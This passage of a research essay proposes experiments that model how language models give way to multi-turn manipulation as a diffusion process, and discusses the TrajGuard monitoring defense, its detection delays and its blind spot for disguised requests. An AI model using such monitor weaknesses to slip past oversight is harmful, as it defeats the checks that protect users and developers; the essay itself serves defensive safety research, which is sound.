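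This also explains why *TrajGuard* detects little at the end of the prompt, where Ri and colleagues could already predict whether the model would refuse. They trained their classifier on that outcome, while *TrajGuard* compares hidden states with those of openly harmful instructions. When the model is about to answer a disguised request, their classifier can predict compliance while *TrajGuard* finds nothing harmful. The models also differ, since the *TrajGuard* experiments used older ones that do not think before replying.

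*TrajGuard* is a defense designed to accumulate evidence. It averages the risk over the last eight tokens and adds the result to a running score in which older values gradually lose weight. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply and has a language model judge whether the text is unsafe. If the text is judged safe, the score resets. Across four models, the defense reduced the average success rate of twelve kinds of manipulation from 52–75% to 2–10%. It stepped in after 18 to 33 tokens for most kinds, but took about 86 for the slowest. By then, several sentences could have reached the user if the software displays the reply as the model writes it.

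## Experiments that would test the diffusion account

Most existing experiments on long conversations had other purposes, and their manipulations, such as adding a safety instruction, could often change several parameters at once. Testing the diffusion account requires manipulations that each target one parameter, and a check that the others stay the same.

### Selective influence in human experiments

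Psychologists test their manipulations for selective influence in this way. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* sets out the strict version, in which difficulty should change only the drift rate, instructions about speed should change only the threshold, and a harder physical response should change only non-decision time. If another parameter also changes, either the manipulation did more than the experimenter intended or the parameter doesn't measure what its name suggests.

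Human data often violate the strict version. In one experiment in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the fitted threshold was 0.17 under instructions to be accurate and 0.08 under instructions to be fast, as expected. But the drift rate was also higher under instructions to be fast, at 0.08 compared with 0.05. *Vision for the blind* reviews several studies that found the opposite, with lower drift rates when people hurried.

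In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) collected 5,000 decisions from each of 20 people, at five levels of time pressure and five levels of difficulty. Response times were least skewed under moderately strong time pressure and more skewed at both extremes. A diffusion model in which time pressure changed only the threshold could not produce this U shape. When the researchers let every parameter vary, time pressure and difficulty each changed all of them, and the fit was still imperfect. An experiment with only two levels of time pressure could not have revealed the U shape.

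Even experts can have trouble telling which parameter changed. Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, gave 17 teams the same 14 data sets from a task with moving dots. Each data set compared two conditions that could differ in difficulty, caution, bias or any combination of these. The teams did not know which of these differed, and each used a different method. On average, 71% of their conclusions were correct, whereas always answering "no difference" would have been right 52% of the time. Teams that used the diffusion model tended to infer a change in non-decision time when the instructions had changed caution. When the questions about non-decision time are excluded, most of these teams were right more than 80% of the time.

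Dutilh and colleagues point out that these mistakes may not all come from the model, because people who want to be accurate might also take longer to make the response movement or try harder. Some conclusions were wrong simply because the bias manipulation had no visible effect on behavior when people were trying to be accurate, so the teams had nothing to detect. Researchers experimenting on language models would need to check that each manipulation works before fitting a diffusion model.

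### A proposed experiment with harmless tasks

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on language models. The proposed study would use three harmless tasks, so researchers could publish all the materials:

- **Persona:** the model answers as a cautious traveler, and the user's messages favor an adventurous one.
- **Fact:** the model gives an answer, and the user disputes it.
- **Arbitrary rule:** the model has to reply in French unless English would suit the user better, and the messages give clues about this.

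The evidence would justify a change in half of the conversations. If it never did, a penalty for wrong changes would penalize every change, and the model could do well by ignoring the user.

A program can score some of these tasks without a judge model. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) pairs each standing instruction with a question that tests it and a short program that scores the reply from 0 to 1. If the instruction is to speak French, for example, the program measures how much of the reply is in French.

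The study would vary three things independently, each at three levels:

| What varies | Parameter that should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction, or strength of activation steering | Starting point | Effect of each message; log-odds at which behavior changes |
| Strength of each message | Drift rate | Log-odds before the first message; log-odds at which behavior changes |
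| Penalty for wrongly changing behavior | Threshold | Log-odds before the first message; effect of each message |

Failure times alone cannot separate the starting point from the threshold, so the study also needs a measure of the evidence that does not depend on the penalty, such as a probe question. In the factual task, the probe could ask which answer is more likely to be true, with no points at stake. The threshold is then the log-odds on the probe at which the model changes its actual answer half of the time. For an ideal decision-maker, the threshold would be 0, 1.6 and 3.0 when the penalty for wrongly changing is 1, 5 and 20 times the penalty for wrongly staying. A language model need not match these values, but its threshold should rise with the penalty, and its probe answers before the first message should stay the same.

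The initial instruction is harder to classify because it remains in the text at every turn. If it sets only the starting point and nothing fades, two groups with different instructions should stay the same distance apart in log-odds throughout the conversation. A shrinking gap would suggest that the instruction's effect fades. If the gap grows with each message, the instruction is changing how much the messages count and should be treated as part of the drift rate.

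Testing three manipulations at three levels each gives 27 combinations. Running 200 conversations per combination on each of three tasks would take 16,200 conversations, less than a fifth of the runs in Bogdanov and colleagues' waiting task.

The experimenters also have to specify where the noise comes from. An open-weight model produces essentially the same probabilities whenever it is given the same text, so if both the user's messages and the model's replies were fixed, all runs would have essentially the same log-odds and there would be almost no noise. Runs can differ only because the model's sampled replies differ or because the messages are worded differently. The experimenters should therefore draw each message from a pool of wordings with similar strength. One version of the experiment would keep the model's own replies in the history, and another would replace them with neutral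 replies. Comparing the two would show how much of the noise comes from the model's replies.

### What the experimenters would record

Each conversation would continue for 20 turns even after the model changed its behavior. The experimenters would record the turn of the first change and every later reversal, because a threshold that ends the process allows no reversals.

For a sample of conversations, the experimenters would also generate many replies from each prefix (the conversation up to a given turn). Twenty replies per prefix can reveal a sudden switch but are too few to measure small steps. At a probability of 50%, the standard error of the log-odds would be about 0.45, almost as large as the change of 0.5 per turn in the earlier examples. For one-word answers, the experimenters should read the probabilities directly.

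The probe question has to stay out of the conversation, because answering it could strengthen or weaken the model's position. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) did this by copying the conversation after turns 3, 6 and 9, giving the model a questionnaire in the copy, and then continuing the original.

The results depend heavily on which questions researchers use as probes. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked models 25 questions about themselves at various points in long coding sessions and in filler text. The average score differed between the two kinds of text by 0.63 on questions about relationships, but by only 0.09 on questions about identity, such as the model's name. A researcher who asked only for the model's name might conclude that nothing had changed. Like *ContextEcho*, the proposed study should include a filler condition, with neutral messages of matched length.

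The first turn may need separate treatment. In *Don't Ask* (2026), an internal measure of wellbeing fell by 0.63 standard deviations over ten turns, but only 0.17 of that drop came after the second turn. Measures of interest and impulsivity also changed most at the start. In a fitted model, this early change could look like the effect of one very strong message. Starting every conversation with two neutral exchanges would keep the early change out of the measurements.

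Researchers may also want to measure the evidence from the model's activations, but *Not One Belief* (2026) gives reasons for caution. It followed questions that models repeatedly answered wrongly, and compared changes in an internal measure of correctness with changes in the likelihood of the answer. The two were almost unrelated, with rank correlations from −0.09 to 0.27. The internal measure rose clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, even on questions not used to train the measure, but this result did not hold for the other models. The proposed study should therefore use the log-odds of the probe answers as its main measure. An activation measure would count as support only if it predicted changes on questions not used to train it.

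Thinking length would be a secondary measure. If evidence accumulates during thinking, raising the penalty should move the longest thinking to later turns, where the log-odds come close to the higher threshold. Comparisons need conversations of equal length and the same sampling settings for direct and thinking replies. Xue and colleagues used different settings for the two kinds of reply with the Qwen models in their letter-counting experiment.

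The content of a model's thinking is less reliable evidence. In the waiting task, agents gave fatigue or boredom as the reason for 19.7% of late failures. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that the models run out of any resource, and think the models are more likely reproducing how people talk about waiting. A model that writes about mounting pressure may also be reproducing how people talk.

### Why fixed scripts should come first

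In the first stage, every user message would come from a script written in advance, because an adaptive user could make selective influence appear to fail even if it held. If a higher penalty raised only the model's threshold, the model would resist for longer, and an adaptive user would respond with stronger arguments. The fitted drift rate would then rise, even though the penalty had not changed the effect of any particular message.

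With a script, the experimenters also know the strength of every turn. They can then fit the actual sequence instead of using the averaging method that Liu and colleagues showed to be unreliable. That method averages the drift rate up to the moment of the decision, so the predictor depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain. For example, in a conversation with strong early messages and weak later ones, an early failure would automatically have a high average drift rate.

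Experiments with adaptive users should come next, because they are closer to the manipulation that developers worry about. As an intermediate stage, experimenters could record an adaptive user's messages in one condition and replay them unchanged in the others. If the drift rate differs across penalties in the live conversations but not in the replayed ones, the difference comes from the user's adaptation. Some replayed messages will not fit the model's replies, so the experimenters would have to check that this mismatch does not weaken the messages.

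### What the rival accounts predict

The table compares the diffusion model with five alternatives when messages push toward a change with equal average strength. The order column refers to the log-odds after the last message when the same messages arrive in a different order.

| Account | Hazard | Order | Spread of first changes | Log-odds in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Near zero at first, then rises and levels off | No effect | Wider when the drift rate is lower | Wander upward, with runs moving further apart |
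| Leaky accumulation | Rises briefly, then stays about level | Later messages count more | Many late changes if the leak is strong | Settle at a level and fall during neutral messages |
| Single jump | Depends on the chance of a jump at each turn | Affects only whether and when a jump occurs | Depends on the timing of jumps | Flat, then one jump, then flat |
| Constant hazard | Flat | No effect | Standard deviation about equal to the mean | Flat, even after a change |
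| Mixed difficulty | Falls when pooled, flat for each question | No effect | Wider than for a constant hazard | Flat, at a different level for each question |
| Noiseless belief model | Keeps rising toward 1 | No effect, because only the number of messages counts | Narrow | Follow the same smooth curve in every run |

Changing the order of messages is the clearest test for a leak. Suppose five messages add 1 each to the total and five add 0.2 each. Without a leak, the total is 6 in either order. With a leak of 25% per turn, the total is 3.2 if the strong messages come last and 1.3 if they come first.

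The variance of the log-odds between runs can also help distinguish the models. With noise of variance 1 per turn and no leak, it should be 4 at turn 4 and 16 at turn 16. With a 25% leak, it should barely grow, from 2.1 to 2.3, and in the noiseless belief model it should be zero at both turns. Measurement error would add to all these figures, but repeated measurements from the same prefix can show how much.

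Even without noise in the log-odds, conversations would fail at different turns because the language model samples each reply. If the log-odds of an unsafe reply rose steadily from −4 by 0.5 per turn, about 99% of conversations would have failed by turn 10, and the standard deviation of the failure time would be 2.3 turns. In the diffusion model with a distance of 4 and a drift rate of 0.5, about 75% would have failed by turn 10, and the standard deviation would be 5.7 turns.

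The timing of changes can also show whether a manipulation acted on the threshold or the drift rate. In the earlier example, doubling the distance from 4 to 8 and halving the drift rate from 0.5 to 0.25 both gave a mean of 16 turns. The share of conversations that have changed by turn t is

Φ((vt − D)/(s√t)) + exp(2vD/s²) · Φ(−(vt + D)/(s√t)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With s = 1 and t = 8, the results are:

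- For D = 8 and v = 0.5, 0.079 + 0.033, or about 11.2%.
- For D = 4 and v = 0.25, 0.240 + 0.125, or about 36.5%.

If evidence arrives in one jump per turn, the standard correction lowers these figures to about 8% and 28%. Even then, about 70 conversations in each condition would be enough to detect the difference nine times out of ten.

The same measurement at turn 8 would not rule out a constant hazard. A hazard of 1/16 per turn also gives a mean of 16 turns, and 40% of conversations would have changed by turn 8, close to the 36.5% under diffusion with the lower drift rate. The difference is much larger at turn 2, when 12% would have changed under a constant hazard and about 1% under diffusion. The experiment therefore needs enough conversations to measure rare early changes, and messages weak enough that most changes do not happen immediately.

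### Parameter recovery and held-out prediction

Before collecting data, researchers should run a parameter recovery study to check that their analysis can recover known parameter values. They choose the values, simulate conversations from them, fit the model to the simulated data and compare the estimates with the true values. For 200 conversations with distance D = 8 and drift rate v = 0.5, all followed until they change, the standard errors should be about 0.4 for the distance and 0.03 for the drift rate. Stopping at turn 20 would make these errors larger. The simulation would also reveal any parameters that the planned data cannot separate.

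When researchers have only failure times, they set the size of the noise by convention. *CogFormer* (2026) sets it to 1, while *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* sets it to 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 in one study can therefore mean the same as a threshold of 1 in another. If experimenters measure log-odds directly, the measurements fix the scale, so they should estimate the noise instead of setting it by convention.

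The next test is to predict held-out data. If selective influence holds, three starting points, three drift rates and three thresholds should describe all 27 combinations. The researchers could estimate these values from 15 combinations and predict the other 12. They could also fit the first ten turns and predict the next ten, where the accounts differ more.

A regression like that of Bogdanov and colleagues would be a useful benchmark for the diffusion model. It has a separate baseline hazard for each turn and a fixed effect for each condition, but no accumulation. The diffusion model's extra assumptions help only if it predicts new combinations better than this regression does.

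### When different models fit the same data

A model that predicts well may still have the wrong mechanism, because different models can produce nearly identical data, a problem psychologists call model mimicry. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated decision-makers that do not accumulate evidence. One kind decides when a single piece of evidence exceeds a threshold and ignores everything weaker. An accumulation model still fitted its choices and response times well.

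In a conversation, a model using this strategy would change its behavior as soon as one message was persuasive enough on its own. If the average strength of messages stayed the same, the hazard would be constant. A developer would then gain little from monitoring accumulated pressure and should concentrate on the strongest individual messages.

Larger samples help to tell the strategies apart, but only slowly. With 120 simulated decisions per data set, the standard comparison did not strongly favor either model in 181 of 200 data sets. With 1,200 decisions, 63 were still undecided, and with 12,000 only one was. Stine and colleagues found that combining two tasks worked better. In one, people responded when they were ready, and in the other, the experimenters ended the stimulus at varying times. A model had to explain both with the same sensitivity to the evidence, and separate trials limited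 its estimate of non-decision time. Under these constraints, the strategy without accumulation failed at least one test for each of the six participants. The accumulation model did well for three of them and had mixed results for the others.

The proposed study could use the same method in two versions. In one, the model could change its answer at any turn. In the other, the experimenters would fill in a neutral "wait" until a chosen turn, then ask for an answer, as Xue and colleagues did with letters. A drift rate estimated from one version should predict the results of the other. The study should also include another rival, considered in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, a strategy that does not accumulate evidence and whose threshold can differ at every position. This strategy could produce a rising hazard in a conversation if the threshold fell from turn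 to turn.

Even different accumulation models can fit the same data about equally well. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* describes a model in which drift rate and noise both grow over time. The model predicted people's choices and response times about as well as standard models with constant values. A good fit with a constant drift rate is therefore weak evidence that the drift rate is constant.

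### Could an accumulation model fit anything?

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) made a more general objection in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*. Accumulation models usually let the drift rate and other parameters vary from one decision to the next. Jones and Dzhafarov proved that if this variation can take any form, the models can exactly match any pattern of choices and response times.

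A simple case without noise shows how this can happen. If the threshold is 4 above the starting point, a conversation that failed at turn 5 must have had a drift rate of 0.8, and one that failed at turn 16 a drift rate of 0.25. By assigning each conversation the drift rate it needs, a researcher can fit any list of failure times perfectly.

In practice, researchers assume a particular form, such as a normal distribution of drift rates. Jones and Dzhafarov argue that the models' predictions come from these assumptions rather than from the idea of accumulation, though most researchers treat the assumptions as technical details. They also found that selective influence restricts the models only through the assumption that instructions about speed and accuracy leave the drift rate unchanged. They consider that assumption questionable, and human experiments have often contradicted it.

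*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) replies that nobody has proposed such an infinitely flexible model in over half a century of research. It calls the mathematical result unsurprising and rejects the conclusion that existing models owe their success to assumptions about distributions. Jones and Dzhafarov answered this and another critical comment in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models* (2014).

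Rafiei and Rahnev showed that the models people actually fit can fail. But a researcher who adds a new source of variation after every failure would gradually approach the unfalsifiable version of the model. The proposed study should therefore settle the form of any variation before collecting data. It could begin with the basic diffusion model, since Dutilh and colleagues found no sign that the full model's extra variability parameters improved the teams' conclusions.

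Repeated runs also keep the researcher from assigning each run whatever drift rate would explain its outcome. Human experiments lack this safeguard because a person may be more alert on one trial than on another, and nobody can observe the difference directly. Two runs of a chat model from the same prefix start from identical text, so they cannot begin with different hidden drift rates. If their log-odds later diverge, the cause must be in the messages or replies that came after the prefix, which the researcher can read and test.

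### Results that would count against the mapping to defenses

Small side effects on other parameters should not be enough to reject the match between defenses and parameters, since even in human experiments a manipulation rarely affects only one parameter. The researchers could compare effects in a common unit, such as the share of conversations that become unsafe by turn 8. Suppose the drift rate is 0.25 and a penalty raises the distance to the threshold from 4 to 6, which reduces the share from 36% to 13%. If the penalty also lowers the drift rate to 0.20, the share falls to 10%, so the side effect accounts for only about a tenth of the total benefit.

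It would be wrong to describe stricter standards as a higher threshold if a higher penalty left the threshold unchanged and mainly reduced the effect of each message. Making a model stricter would then lower its drift rate, and the benefit late in a conversation would be larger than the threshold account predicts. Similarly, it would be wrong to describe instructions as a lower starting point if the gap between instructions started near zero and grew with every message.

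To test whether any single running total can explain the model's behavior, experimenters could find pairs of conversations with equal log-odds on the probe but very different histories, such as ten weak messages in one and two strong messages in the other. They would then give both the same next message. If only the total matters, the model should be equally likely to change its behavior in both. A consistent difference would mean that the model responds to something in the history that the total leaves out, and adjusting the starting point, drift rate or threshold would not explain it.

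The account would also fail if a model with a single jump or a constant hazard predicted new conversations better than the diffusion model. In that case, there would be no gradual accumulation for a reminder to offset or a monitor to detect early.

Finally, the manipulations might be selective in one task but not in another. A penalty could raise the threshold for facts but change the drift rate for personas. Developers then could not assume that a defense changes the same parameter for medical advice as for weapons. Refusals differ even more from the tested tasks, because models have had far more training on them than on whether to speak French. Researchers would have to repeat the main comparisons on refusals before using the results to choose a defense.
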